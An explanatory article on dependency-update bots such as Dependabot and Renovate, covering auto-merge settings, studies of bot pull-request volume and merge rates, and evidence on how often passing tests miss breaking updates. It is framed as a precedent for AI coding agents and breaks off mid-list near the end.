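# Dependency-update bots and automatic merging as a precedent for AI agents that commit code

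## What are dependency-update bots, and how can their changes merge without a person?

A dependency-update bot is a program that watches for new versions of the outside software a project uses and proposes changes to adopt them. The best known today are Dependabot, which belongs to the code-hosting company GitHub, and the open-source Renovate. Many teams let these changes merge into their code without human review, as long as the project's automatic tests pass. This practice is about a decade old and has left a long public record, which makes it a useful precedent for coding agents, which are language models that read a body of code, edit its files, run commands and propose changes of their own. An update bot is much more limited, since it follows fixed rules and normally edits only the files that list versions.

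### Basic terms

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which also stores every past change to them. Each recorded change is a commit. Much of the software a project needs comes from elsewhere, and developers call each outside piece a dependency. He, He and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, count libraries, frameworks and development tools as dependencies, and say a project usually has tens to thousands of them. Developers choose only some of these. The rest are transitive dependencies, which other dependencies need, and the developers may never have heard of them.

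Two files record a project's dependencies. The manifest, called package.json in JavaScript projects, lists the dependencies that the developers chose, often with a range of acceptable versions for each. The lockfile records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency that the project installs, so that two machines using the same lockfile install the same software. Installation tools download the packages from a public catalogue called a registry, which for JavaScript is npm.

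Version numbers usually follow a convention called semantic versioning, which has three parts, major.minor.patch. A bug fix changes version 4.2.1 to 4.2.2. A new feature that leaves existing uses intact changes it to 4.3.0, and a change that may break existing uses changes it to 5.0.0. npm describes the convention as a way for developers to tell their users how much a change will affect them. Nothing enforces it, so the number's accuracy depends on the judgement of whoever published the release. Below version 1.0.0, the convention allows breaking changes at any time.

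Developers on a team rarely write directly to the main branch, the version of the code that everyone shares. They work on a separate branch and then open a pull request, a proposed change that machines can test and colleagues can review before it is merged into the main branch. (GitLab calls this a merge request.) Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change. A build is green if every required check passed and red if any of them failed. Auto-merge merges a pull request without a person's decision once it meets conditions that someone set in advance.

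### One update, from release to production

In July 2019 a developer merged a Dependabot pull request that updated one package in a personal blog, babel-preset-gatsby, from version 0.2.1 to 0.2.7. GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* identifies it as the millionth to be merged. The update was routine, so it illustrates the usual sequence.

The package's maintainers publish 0.2.7 to the registry. At this point nothing happens to the blog, whose lockfile still names 0.2.1. Some time later the bot runs on its schedule, reads the manifest, looks up each package in the registry and finds that a newer version exists. It creates a branch and edits the manifest there. In a package.json file that pins exact versions, the edit takes this form:

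```diff
-    "babel-preset-gatsby": "0.2.1",
+    "babel-preset-gatsby": "0.2.7",
```

The line with the plus sign replaces the line with the minus sign. The bot also regenerates the lockfile to record the new version and any transitive dependencies it needs, which can change hundreds of lines. Neither file contains the new release's code, so someone who reads the whole pull request sees the version numbers change but has to look in the package's own repository to see what its maintainers changed.

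Next the bot opens a pull request. Dependabot fills the description with release notes, a changelog and links to the package's commits where it can find them, though He and colleagues found no release notes in 24.8% of the Dependabot pull requests they collected. CI then starts on a clean machine, installs everything the new lockfile lists, builds the project and runs the tests. If the build and tests pass, either a person or auto-merge merges the pull request. Many projects also deploy automatically, so each merge into the main branch starts a process that releases the new version to users. With both kinds of automation switched on, code that a stranger published in the morning can be running in production by the afternoon without anyone in the project doing anything.

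Most projects have several updates waiting at once, and these conflict because they all edit the same lockfile. Renovate's documentation gives an example in which the bot opens separate branches for two packages. The first branch passes its tests and merges, so the second now conflicts with the new lockfile. Renovate rebuilds the second branch on top of the updated code and merges it only after CI has tested it again, this time with both updates included.

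### From Greenkeeper to native Dependabot

Developers had good reason to want help with updates. GitHub's *Introducing new ways to keep your code secure* (2019) cited industry data in which more than 70% of vulnerabilities remained unpatched after 30 days. He et al. cite an earlier study of 4,600 Java projects, 81.5% of which still had outdated dependencies, partly because their developers did not know newer versions existed.

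Greenkeeper, which started in 2015 and served JavaScript projects, was one of the first dependency-update services. Renovate was first released in January 2017. Dependabot followed a few months later. GitHub dates the bot's first merged pull request to April 2017, and He and colleagues date its preview release to May.

Rhys Arkins created Renovate after losing half a day to a browser problem caused by a dependency, which a newer version of that dependency had already fixed. He had switched off automatic updates because no existing service supported the repository layout of his rental-information site in Singapore. In an early interview, SurviveJS's *renovate*, Arkins contrasted his approach with Greenkeeper's. As he saw it, the older services notified developers when an update had broken their software, and pinned the version only then. He preferred to pin every version from the start and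 update only to releases that had passed the project's tests. His feature list already included automatic merging by policy, for instance for minor updates only.

GitHub announced in May 2019 that it had bought Dependabot, and began building the bot into its own site. Greenkeeper's makers wrote in their farewell that dependency updates had "arrived in the mainstream", with hosting platforms now offering them directly, and that they needed a larger partner to keep up. They joined the security company Snyk and shut Greenkeeper down on 3 June 2020, two days after GitHub launched routine version updates in its native Dependabot as a public beta. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates are now generally available!* (2021) announced the end of the beta that March. The older product, by then renamed Dependabot Preview, closed in August 2021, after its users had merged more than seven million of its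 pull requests. AppSec Santa's *GitHub Dependabot*, drawing on GitHub's 2025 Octoverse report, puts the number of repositories with Dependabot configured at over 846,000.

### Version updates and security updates

Dependabot opens pull requests for two kinds of update, which GitHub's *Keep all your packages up to date with Dependabot* (2020) distinguishes by their triggers. Version updates run on a schedule. Developers add a configuration file, dependabot.yml, that states what kind of packages to check, where the manifest is and how often to check, and the bot proposes the latest version of any outdated package, whether or not the old one has a problem. Security updates respond to published vulnerabilities. GitHub monitors the National Vulnerability Database and other sources, alerts the owners of repositories that use an affected package and, where it can, opens a pull request that moves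 to the closest version without the vulnerability. Security updates need no configuration file.

Security updates and version updates carry different risks. A security update moves a dependency to the nearest version that fixes a known vulnerability, and delaying it leaves the project exposed. A version update moves to the newest release, which the fewest people have tried, and may skip many releases to get there. Delaying a version update usually does little harm, and since July 2026 Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before proposing one. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* defends this wait as protection against malicious releases that are caught quickly. Version updates are also far more common, so most of the updates an auto-merge policy covers are routine. He and colleagues collected 540,665 Dependabot pull requests from 1,823 active projects and could identify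 only 6.9% as security updates.

### Auto-merge in Renovate

In Renovate, auto-merge is a setting. The project's documentation gives this example, which covers a very common policy:

```json
{
  "packageRules": [
    {
      "matchUpdateTypes": ["minor", "patch"],
      "matchCurrentVersion": "!/^0/",
      "automerge": true
    }
  ]
}
```

"packageRules" contains a list of rules, each of which applies only to updates that meet its conditions. The single rule here has two conditions. "matchUpdateTypes" restricts it to minor and patch releases, so a person must still merge major releases. "matchCurrentVersion" checks the version now in use. The pattern ^0 matches version numbers that begin with zero, and the exclamation mark negates it, so the rule skips every package that has not yet reached 1.0.0. "automerge" lets Renovate merge updates that meet both conditions once the tests pass. Under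 this rule, the blog update from 0.2.1 to 0.2.7 would not have merged automatically, although its number makes it look like the most harmless kind of change.

Renovate's maintainers recommend auto-merge for updates that the developer would merge by hand anyway, such as a testing-tool update that passes the tests, or an update to the web framework under an API with complete test coverage. They advise against it when someone wants to read the changelog or code first.

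The merge can take a couple of hours. Renovate requires a branch to be up to date with the main branch before merging it, and it merges at most one branch per run. By default, it uses the hosting platform's auto-merge function for the final step. If a repository uses a merge queue, which tests each change together with the changes ahead of it, Renovate's pull requests can also go through the queue.

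Some other options reduce human involvement further. Renovate can merge updates without a pull request. It tests the update on a branch, pushes the commit straight to the main branch if the tests pass, and opens a pull request only if they fail. The documentation calls the successful updates "silent" because their only trace is a commit in the history. When Renovate does use pull requests, it does not assign reviewers to those due to auto-merge unless their tests fail. It will not auto-merge in a repository that has no tests unless the "ignoreTests" setting is turned on.

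A team may also require a second person to approve every change. Renovate cannot merge its own pull requests under such a rule, but some helper apps for GitHub exist only to approve them, so a program satisfies the rule. The University of Cambridge has a similar requirement for its developers but approves Renovate's changes automatically, and in August 2026 it made a "moderate" level of auto-merge the default in its shared configuration. Its guidebook calls the arrangement "no scarier" than pressing GitLab's auto-merge button, which its teams do all the time. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but a developer who presses the button has at least had the chance to look at that particular change, while under the default, changes can merge without anyone having looked at them.

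### Why GitHub left it out of Dependabot

The original Dependabot had auto-merge too. Arko (2022), in *Automatic Dependabot merges*, fondly remembered a checkbox on a web dashboard that made the bot merge each pull request as soon as the tests passed. Other users turned on auto-merge in a configuration file. Apache's commit *chore: Switch to GitHub-native Dependabot* deletes one such file, which had allowed automatic merging of minor updates for all of a project's dependencies. The replacement file has no such setting because the native version didn't offer one.

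GitHub deliberately left auto-merge out of Dependabot. GitHub's *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* (2021) explained that the company always recommends verifying dependencies before merging them, and so would not support auto-merge "for the foreseeable future". In a fuller statement, preserved in a Stack Overflow reply, GitHub worried about auto-merge "being used to quickly propagate a malicious package across the ecosystem". An attacker who takes over a popular package can publish a malicious release, and if thousands of repositories accept new releases within hours, the malicious code spreads before anyone has examined it. Auto-merging may be sensible for a single team, but GitHub was considering what happens when a very large number of teams do it.

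Many developers disagreed. In a survey by He and colleagues, 19 of 84 respondents wanted auto-merge, many of them aware of the danger. One said that auto-merge "is something that basically already happens when I merge such PRs". Another merged about 60 updates a day, could not tell whether an attacker had published any of them, and wanted a central authority to vet them. Auto-merge removes a safeguard if people inspect each new release before merging, but it removes very little if they only glance at a green tick. *Manage dependencies with Dependabot*, from the British government's GOV.UK team, leans toward the second view. It describes a careful manual review, which includes checking that the release's author is a regular contributor, but says that human review "may not offer significant security benefits" and that tests and security scanning should come first. These arguments don't fully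 address GitHub's worry about speed, because even a careless person who merges once a week slows down a bad release.

GitHub declined to build the feature. In the same 2021 announcement, it pointed users who had vetted their dependencies, or who used only internal ones, to third-party apps and GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs in a repository. A study by He and colleagues found that such tools had merged 8.17% of the pull requests in its sample, which ends in February 2022.

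### Auto-merge for Dependabot

GitHub's documentation includes a ready-made workflow, a file of instructions for GitHub Actions. It starts whenever a pull request is opened and stops unless the author is Dependabot. It then runs a helper program that extracts the dependency's name, whether the project needs it in production or only during development, and whether the update is major, minor or patch. If the name matches a chosen package and the update is a patch, the workflow runs `gh pr merge --auto --merge`.

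The "auto" option in that command turns on GitHub's auto-merge function for the pull request, and GitHub merges it only once it meets the main branch's protection rules. Those rules are set in the repository's settings, not in the workflow file, so GitHub warns users in its documentation to turn on the rule that requires status checks to pass. If a team copies the workflow but overlooks that setting, GitHub can merge a pull request even when its tests fail.

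Teams set their own policy in the metadata step. Nais, an application platform from Norway's labour and welfare administration, publishes a version that allows all non-major updates, plus major updates to GitHub Actions components. *Dependabot auto-merge*, the workflow used in the Ruby programming language's own repository, adds a step that checks every thirty seconds whether a named group of tests has finished. A comment on its first line links to another project's workflow as the source.

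Until January 2026, a developer could tell Dependabot to merge a change by commenting "@dependabot merge". GitHub (2026) removed that command and several like it, and referred users to the site's ordinary merging functions. Dependabot still writes changes, but they are now accepted through the same process as changes from people.

### Updates that nobody proposes

New releases can also enter a project without a pull request or a test run for the change. A manifest may specify a range of versions, and in npm's notation "^1.4.2" accepts anything from 1.4.2 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. If the project has no lockfile, every fresh installation takes the newest release in that range. Suppose a faulty 1.5.0 appears at noon. A developer who corrects a spelling mistake at 12:05 may see the build fail because of the new release, and a server that installs its own copy at one o'clock may run a version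 that the project's tests have never run against. Reverting the last commit does not help, because no commit introduced the new version.

Greenkeeper developed among projects that worked this way, and one of its services was to open an issue when a new release within the permitted range broke the build. He and colleagues summarise research which found that these warnings created a lot of work and that many were false alarms, actually caused by the project's own CI. Arkins preferred fixed versions in response to the same situation.

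Renovate's lockfile maintenance option leaves the manifest alone and refreshes the lockfile with the newest versions that the ranges allow. A project without a lockfile would have picked up the same versions anyway, but with lockfile maintenance they arrive together in a dated commit, after a passing build, and a developer can revert that commit. Renovate's maintainers consider this probably the lowest-risk kind of update to auto-merge. GitHub's worry about the rapid spread of malicious packages applies to auto-merge, but it applies more strongly to an open range with no lockfile, where a bad release does not have to pass any tests.

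## How do maintainers cope with the number of bot pull requests?

Each update that a bot proposes is small, but there are many of them. In the sample that He and colleagues collected, the median project had received 204 pull requests from Dependabot in about two years, and some had received thousands. Across GitHub, Dependabot opened more than 75 million in 2022, according to GitHub's *A smarter, quieter Dependabot* (2023). The load can be especially heavy on the first day, because a project that has just switched the bot on may be many versions behind on many packages. GitHub warns in its documentation that pull requests may appear within minutes.

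Bot pull requests are unevenly distributed across projects. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) counted 95,516 Dependabot pull requests in 1,462 popular repositories between July 2025 and April 2026, an average of 65 each. The median was only 19 among the 1,327 repositories that had set no waiting period for new releases. JavaScript projects receive a disproportionate number. They made up 44% of He and colleagues' sample, but npm packages accounted for 65% of the pull requests. The five packages that Dependabot updated most often were all mainly development tools or type definitions, which don't run in production. One of them, @types/node, accounted for 29,352 pull requests.

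### Update suspicion and notification fatigue

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects on GitHub. Of these, 2,578 received pull requests from Greenkeeper, 3,619 displayed a badge on their project page that turned red when dependencies were out of date, and 1,273 used neither. Projects with Greenkeeper upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, and projects with badges 1.4 times as often. A badge does not update anything, so much of the increase may come from reminding developers, or from the kind of developer who installs such a tool.

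The developers merged only 32% of the Greenkeeper pull requests that CI had built and 27% of those it had not. Mirhosseini and Parnin gave two explanations, which later researchers have kept using.

Mirhosseini and Parnin used the term "upgrade suspicion" for a developer's expectation that an update will break something, often because an earlier one did. This suspicion had some basis, since 24% of the builds for Greenkeeper's pull requests failed. Projects with Greenkeeper also went back to older versions more often than the other projects, typically two or three days after upgrading. One of the 62 developers they surveyed had updated a .NET library to fix some bugs, ran into new ones, and no longer saw why anyone would change software that worked.

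Notification fatigue sets in when a bot sends so many pull requests that developers stop paying attention to them. Package authors contribute to this by publishing in bursts. The developers of request, a popular npm package, released several versions within minutes to remove leftover debugging code and a stray comma, and each release could trigger another pull request in every project that used the package. Survey participants asked to receive such updates in a single batch. Neighbourhoodie (2025), the company behind Greenkeeper, recalls that the number of pull requests was already putting off some users in the weeks after the bot's release.

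These two problems make each other worse, because a suspicious developer wants to look closely at every update, but there are too many for that to be practical.

### Why many pull requests go unmerged

Later studies found much higher merge rates. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,904 JavaScript projects that had received security updates from Dependabot between 2017 and 2020. Developers had merged 65.42% of the 13,003 pull requests that were no longer open, in a median time of one day.

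They also read the discussions on the pull requests that had closed without merging. In 50.8% of cases, a newer pull request for the same dependency had replaced the old one, and in another 30.1% someone had already made the update by hand. Failing tests accounted for 3.2%, or about 1% of all the pull requests that were no longer open. The merge rate therefore understates how many updates developers accept. For example, if a package has three releases before a developer looks, the bot may open three pull requests and close the first two itself. If the developer then merges the third, the package is fully up to date, but the merge rate is only 33%.

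Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Dependencies*, looked directly for signs of fatigue. They studied 4,195 security updates from 978 JavaScript projects, dating from June 2019 to May 2020. Developers had merged 57% of them. Projects that received one or two updates merged 49% on average and projects that received eleven or more merged 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If volume wore people down, the projects with more updates should have merged a smaller share. But the median project received only three updates in the year, and the busiest received 67. Routine version updates arrive in much larger numbers, so this result is weak evidence about how maintainers cope with them.

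A study by He and colleagues covered both version and security updates from Dependabot. Developers merged 70.13% of the version updates, with a median time of about four hours, and 74.53% of the security updates. These rates are probably higher than those of Dependabot's users in general, because the study included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests. This excluded teams that switched the bot on and ignored it from the start.

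Two more recent studies of scientific software found similar merge rates for Dependabot. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers Galaxy, a platform for data analysis, where developers merged 68.61% of Dependabot's pull requests and 88.74% of those from people. The median time to merge was seven or eight hours for both groups. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports a merge rate of 72.13% for Dependabot at nf-core, a community that maintains analysis pipelines, compared with 96.93% for people and 98.46% for Renovate. The two bots may have been handling different packages under different settings, and every pull request that Dependabot replaces with a newer one lowers its rate, so these figures don't show that Renovate's updates are better.

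### Do bots keep dependencies up to date?

A better test of a bot is whether the project's dependencies become more current. He and colleagues measured this with technical lag. For each direct dependency, they counted the days from the release of the version in use to the release of the newest version, treated negative results as zero, and averaged the results. A project with two direct dependencies, one current and one whose installed version was released 60 days before the newest, has a lag of 30 days.

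In 613 npm projects, the mean lag was 73.7 days three months before the project adopted Dependabot, 49.0 days on the day of adoption and 25.4 days three months later. The medians were 16.3, 14.0 and 3.6 days. The mean was therefore already falling before adoption, by slightly more than it fell afterwards. To separate the bot's effect from this trend, the study used a regression that allowed for a sudden jump at adoption, which gave an estimated drop of about 31 days. This is decent evidence that Dependabot helps, but developers who are setting up a bot may well update everything by hand in the same week, which would look identical in the data. The analysis also left out projects that gave up on Dependabot within 90 days.

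In a survey of 131 developers by He and colleagues, about 91% agreed that Dependabot kept their dependencies up to date. Some never merged its pull requests. They treated each one as a notice of a new version and updated all their dependencies together with their package manager. One asked for a single panel listing the available updates, because this use didn't require a pull request for each package.

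### Settings that reduce the volume

Most projects initially set Dependabot to propose many updates, but many later scale it back. In the configurations that He and colleagues examined, 56.2% had Dependabot check for updates daily and only 7% monthly, and 86.7% let it update every dependency. About 43% of the projects had changed a setting that affects the number of pull requests, and 336 had made the checks less frequent. Of the changes made to the limit on open pull requests more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it. One project reduced its limit to a single open pull request.

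Other maintainers stopped using Dependabot entirely. A study by He and colleagues found that 206 of its 1,823 projects (11.3%) had dropped it, including 26 that belonged to one organisation, octokit. Only 27 of the 206 had recorded why, and some gave several reasons. Nine mentioned notification fatigue, seven the inability to group updates and seven trouble with a package manager. Three complained about the cost of CI, which one of them described as "what killed us with Dependabot". Most of the 206 projects (141) switched to another automated method, and 122 of those chose Renovate, which could already group updates.

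In the survey, however, 31% of respondents said Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, while 47% disagreed. Respondents thought the number depended on how many dependencies a project had and how quickly its ecosystem changed, with JavaScript projects getting many more pull requests than Ruby ones.

Dependabot now supports grouping as well. A configuration that uses all the main controls looks like this:

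```yaml
version: 2
updates:
  - package-ecosystem: "npm"
    directory: "/"
    schedule:
      interval: "weekly"
    open-pull-requests-limit: 3
    groups:
      routine:
        patterns: ["*"]
        update-types: ["minor", "patch"]
    ignore:
      - dependency-name: "webpack"
        update-types: ["version-update:semver-major"]
```

On the weekly schedule, a package with three releases between Monday and Friday produces at most one pull request, but an ordinary bug fix can wait a week.

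The `open-pull-requests-limit` setting caps how many of the bot's version updates can be open at once (the default is five). If difficult updates that nobody has time for fill the limit, the bot stops proposing others, and the project falls behind on easy updates without anyone noticing.

The "groups" entry collects all minor and patch updates into one pull request called "routine", while each major update still gets its own. The "ignore" rule stops the bot from proposing new major versions of webpack, a tool that bundles JavaScript files. Developers use such rules to stop pull requests for packages that generate too many, and also to stay on an old version. The rule stays in force until someone deletes it.

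A team can also set aside regular time for the bot's pull requests without changing the bot. FlowFuse's *Dependency Updates*, a page from a software company's handbook, assigns one engineer each week to spend about 30 minutes on Dependabot's pull requests across all the company's repositories. The engineer reads the release notes and merges small updates first. Someone who knows the affected code handles major updates separately. The schedule is weekly because Dependabot stops resolving conflicts in a pull request that has been open for 30 days, which makes a neglected backlog harder to clear.

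### Ten updates, separately and together

Grouping updates was the feature developers requested most in He and colleagues' survey, with 29 of 84 respondents asking for it. It has both benefits and drawbacks when, for example, ten waiting updates all edit the same lockfile and the project requires a passing CI run on an up-to-date branch before each merge.

If the bot opens ten pull requests, CI runs ten times. Merging the first leaves the other nine out of date. If the bot rebuilds only the next in line after each merge, CI runs nine more times, for a total of 19. If it rebuilds every open pull request after every merge, CI runs nine more times, then eight, then seven, and so on, for a total of 55. Somebody also has to approve all ten. A single pull request that groups the ten updates needs one CI run and one approval, although a careful reviewer still has to read ten sets of release notes.

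Suppose one of the ten updates breaks the tests. If each update has its own pull request, the other nine can still merge, but a grouped pull request blocks all ten, and the test results may not show which update is responsible. A developer can find it by testing five of the updates, then about half of whichever five contains the fault, and so on. This takes at most four runs. One more run confirms that the remaining nine work together.

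| | Ten pull requests | One grouped pull request |
|---|---|---|
| CI runs if all ten work | 19 to 55 | 1 |
| Approvals if all ten work | 10 | 1 |
| CI runs if one is broken | 18 to 55 | up to 6 |
| Updates held up by the broken one | none of the other nine | all of the other nine |
| Finding the broken update | the red build identifies it | a person may have to search |

When an update breaks the build, a grouped pull request still needs fewer machine runs than separate ones, but it takes up a developer's time where separate ones wouldn't. If each update has a 2% chance of breaking the build, independently of the others, a group of ten fails about 18% of the time. At 5%, it fails 40% of the time. At the 24% that Mirhosseini and Parnin recorded for Greenkeeper, it would fail 94% of the time and grouping would be useless. This is a good reason to group minor and patch updates and keep major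 ones separate, which is roughly what the survey respondents meant by asking for "safe" updates together and "unsafe" ones alone.

Some packages belong in a single grouped pull request regardless of the failure rate. The many packages that make up Babel, a JavaScript compiler, share a version number and are released together. Some sets of packages work only if a project updates all of them at once, so separate pull requests can all fail their checks even though nothing is wrong with the new release.

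If updates merge automatically, without a person's approval, ten pull requests take no more of the maintainers' attention than one, and the only added burden is CI time. Keeping each update in its own pull request then has a clear advantage, because if the tests miss a fault, maintainers can revert one update instead of ten. One respondent to He and colleagues' survey wanted this arrangement, with notifications only when tests failed. Auto-merging is still a minority practice. Based on Tanaka and colleagues' figures, about 14% of their repositories had used GitHub's own auto-merge function on at least one Dependabot pull request, though that excludes merges by third-party tools.

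### The case for turning routine updates off

Some experienced maintainers think the whole stream of pull requests is a mistake. Filippo Valsorda argues this forcefully in *Turn Dependabot Off* (2026). Valsorda, who led the security team of the Go programming language in 2020 and 2021, maintains a cryptography package that much Go software depends on, mostly through a popular database driver. In February 2026 he fixed a bug with a one-line change to a function that, by his account, almost nobody uses. The next day Dependabot opened thousands of pull requests, each with a security alert, against projects that the bug did not affect. One went to a repository that did not import the part of the package containing the faulty function.

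Valsorda also objects that developers who see constant irrelevant alerts will just merge each update and move on, even though a real vulnerability may require them to replace passwords and keys or warn users. He recommends replacing Dependabot with two automatic daily jobs. One runs govulncheck, a scanner that reports a vulnerability only if the project's code can reach the vulnerable function. The other runs the project's tests against the newest versions of its dependencies without adopting them, so malicious code in a new release would reach the test machine but not the users. The team then updates when it suits its own schedule, perhaps all at once at the start of a release cycle.

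The usual argument against postponing updates is that it makes urgent ones harder. npm made this argument on its blog when introducing Greenkeeper to its business customers, and Snyk repeated it when it took over Greenkeeper's users. Both companies were promoting an update service, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a project still uses version 2 of a library whose maintainers fix a serious vulnerability only in version 5. The team has to work through three sets of breaking changes while its users are exposed, whereas a team already on version 5 only has to change the version number.

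There is little evidence for the size of this effect. Mohayeji and colleagues found that when developers passed over a security pull request and fixed the vulnerability by hand, the fix took considerably longer, sometimes several months. That shows the value of ready-made security updates, which a team can keep even if it turns version updates off. It does not show that outdated dependencies caused the delay, since those developers may have considered the vulnerability unimportant. Settling this would require comparing how long urgent fixes take in up-to-date and outdated projects.

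Valsorda accepts that frequent updates reveal problems early and keep emergency changes small, and he believes the daily test run provides both benefits. The run clearly reveals problems early, but it is less certain to keep emergency changes small. The commands he suggests, `go get -u` for Go and `npm update` for JavaScript, normally stay within the current major version, so the tests don't cover the migrations that take the most work. Someone also has to act when a run fails, and because it tests all the new versions together, they must work out which one caused the failure, as with a grouped pull request. For a Go project with an attentive maintainer, his arrangement is probably better than a queue of pull requests that nobody reads. The case is weaker for a JavaScript project with hundreds of fast-moving dependencies, because Valsorda names no npm equivalent of govulncheck and a year's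 worth of postponed updates would be a large job to do at once.

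## What does a green build show about a dependency update?

A green build shows that the project still builds and passes its tests with the new version of a dependency. The strength of this evidence depends on what the tests run. Developers write tests mainly to check their own code, and mostly assume that the libraries they use work.

Suppose an online shop uses a library to work out delivery dates. One of its tests orders a book on a Tuesday in March and checks that the confirmation page shows delivery that Thursday. If a new version of the library miscounts public holidays, the test will run that version and still pass, because no holiday falls in that week. Other tests may not run the library they depend on at all. When a library contacts an outside service, developers often replace it in tests with a stand-in that returns fixed answers, so that the tests run quickly and give the same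 result every time. If the shop does this with its payment library, those tests will pass however a new version of that library behaves.

### How much of a dependency tests reach

In *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2022) measured this gap in Java projects. They began with 1,823 GitHub repositories that displayed a badge from a testing or code-quality service, and could build and monitor 521 of them. These projects are probably better tested than most. For each project, they listed the library functions its code could call, ran the tests and recorded which of those functions the tests reached. If a project can call 50 library functions and its tests run 29, its dependency coverage is 58%.

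The median project's coverage was 58% for direct dependencies, and 67 projects (13%) had coverage below 10%. For transitive dependencies the median was 21%, which is probably too low because the method for listing possible calls includes some that can never happen.

A test can also run a faulty function and still pass. To find out how often this happens, Hejderup and Gousios took library functions that a project's tests already ran and introduced one small fault at a time, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Each altered copy stood in for a faulty update. They ran the tests against about 1.12 million of these copies across 262 of the projects.

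On average, the tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. In a quarter of the projects, the tests caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies. A good test suite can therefore catch most of these faults, but most projects don't have one.

These detection rates leave out functions that the tests never run, where any fault would go undetected. Multiplying coverage by detection gives an overall rate of roughly 27% for direct dependencies and 7% for transitive ones. This estimate is crude because it combines medians from one set of projects with averages from another. It also applies only to subtle faults, where the altered code still compiled and ran but could give wrong results. Many real breaking changes are much easier to spot.

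### Checking without tests

Hejderup and Gousios also built Uppdatera, a tool that uses static analysis to examine an update without running any code. It compares the source code of the old and new versions and lists the functions whose logic has changed. It then maps which functions call which, from the project's own code down through its dependencies. If any path leads from the project to a changed function, Uppdatera flags the update as possibly unsafe.

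The tool doesn't rely on tests, so it can cover code that tests never reach. It flagged an average of 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in transitive ones. Most of the faults it missed involved libraries such as Spring, a Java web framework, that generate or load code while the program runs, so the call never appears in the source.

However, a path to a changed function doesn't mean the change does harm. Over two weeks in April 2020, Hejderup and Gousios examined 22 new Dependabot pull requests by hand, reading each change and tracing how the project used the library. They judged 15 of the updates safe and four unsafe. The other three were for libraries that the project declared but never used. The projects' tests missed three of the four unsafe updates and failed on one safe one. Uppdatera flagged all four unsafe updates but also seven of the 15 safe ones, often because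 the library's maintainers had tidied up their code without changing what it did.

Twenty of the 22 pull requests had green builds, and three of those 20 were judged unsafe. The sample is far too small to give a reliable rate, and the project's maintainers confirmed only one of the four judgements that an update was unsafe. In that case, an update to commons-lang3, a widely used Apache library, changed how the library calculated the similarity between two pieces of text and would have broken part of a media server.

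Whether an update is safe also depends on how a project uses the library. Hejderup and Gousios give the example of a library function that starts to misbehave when its input is above 50. A project that only passes in numbers below 20 can update safely, but one that passes in whatever its users type cannot, even though the release is the same.

### Breaks that turn a build red

The breaking updates that builds do catch are mostly cruder than the planted faults. *BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) collects 571 breaking updates from 153 Java projects as a common set for researchers. It defines a breaking dependency update as a pair of commits that differ only in the version of one dependency, where the build passes at the first commit and fails at the second.

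A machine can easily check this definition, and Reyes and colleagues ran every build three times on both Linux and Windows to check that the failures were consistent. But the definition excludes any update that breaks the software while the build stays green, so BUMP can be used to study how builds fail but not how often breaking updates pass the build.

In 43% of the cases, the project no longer compiled, most often because it referred to something the new version had removed or renamed. Another 33% failed during testing. A further 21% broke a rule the project had set for itself, such as requiring two libraries to agree on the version of a third that both use. Even among the 188 test failures, crashes were more common than wrong answers. Only 60 updates, about a tenth of the whole collection, involved a test that found a mismatch between the actual and expected results.

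How likely a build is to catch a break therefore depends heavily on the kind of break. If a Java library drops a function that the project calls directly, compilation will normally fail, even without tests. If the function is still there but returns something different, a test has to call it with an input that triggers the difference and check the result. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between explicit and implicit failures, and cites an automated upgrade at Spotify in September 2026 that passed its checks and then failed for users.

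Plain JavaScript has no compiler to check for missing functions, so even a removed function can go unnoticed until the line that calls it runs. This matters for Dependabot because most of the pull requests in He and colleagues' sample were for npm packages.

CI is well placed to catch bad updates to development tools, because it runs many of them on every build. Classmethod's *The Story of How Dependabot's Major Version Bumps Broke* (2026) describes a project that auto-merged even major updates if CI passed. In July 2026 Dependabot proposed version 10 of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. A popular plugin still called a function that ESLint 10 had removed, so the check crashed and the build failed. An update to TypeScript 7 also failed, because other tools relied on an interface that the new version lacked. The team told Dependabot to stop proposing major versions of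 both. Nobody had reviewed either update beforehand, but the build stopped both because it ran the tools in the same way as the developers did.

### Breaking changes in minor and patch releases

Auto-merge policies often use the version number to identify safe updates, assuming that minor and patch releases don't break anything. BUMP includes several counterexamples. Updating the reporting library JasperReports from 6.18.1 to 6.19.1, a minor release, stopped one project from compiling because the library now expected a decimal where it had accepted a whole number. A minor update of Jackson, which reads and writes data files, caused six test failures in another project. Two of the four updates that Hejderup and Gousios judged unsafe were also minor releases, and the tests missed both.

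Some of this comes from carelessness, but a careful maintainer can break things too. Fixing a bug changes the library's behaviour, and some users' code may depend on the old behaviour. The maintainer can't rule this out because they can't see all the code that uses the package.

The number also describes only the package named in the pull request, so a patch release of that package can bring in a much bigger change to one of its dependencies. In BUMP, 316 of the 571 updates changed the versions of other packages that the updated package depends on. The largest changed 81 dependencies, although the developer would have seen a one-line edit.

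These cases show that minor and patch releases can break the projects that use them, but not how often, since BUMP contains only failures. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) provides a rate for updates in general, based on 18,415 Java packages with 142,355 direct dependencies, 71.6% of them out of date. When the researchers updated the outdated dependencies, 11.58% of the updates contained breaking changes that affected the package using them. An outdated dependency may be years behind, so many of these updates were probably larger than the ones a bot proposes each week. A team that updates regularly and merges only minor and patch releases can expect a lower rate.

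### How many broken updates get through

Three quantities determine how far a team can trust a green build:

- b is the share of proposed updates that break something.
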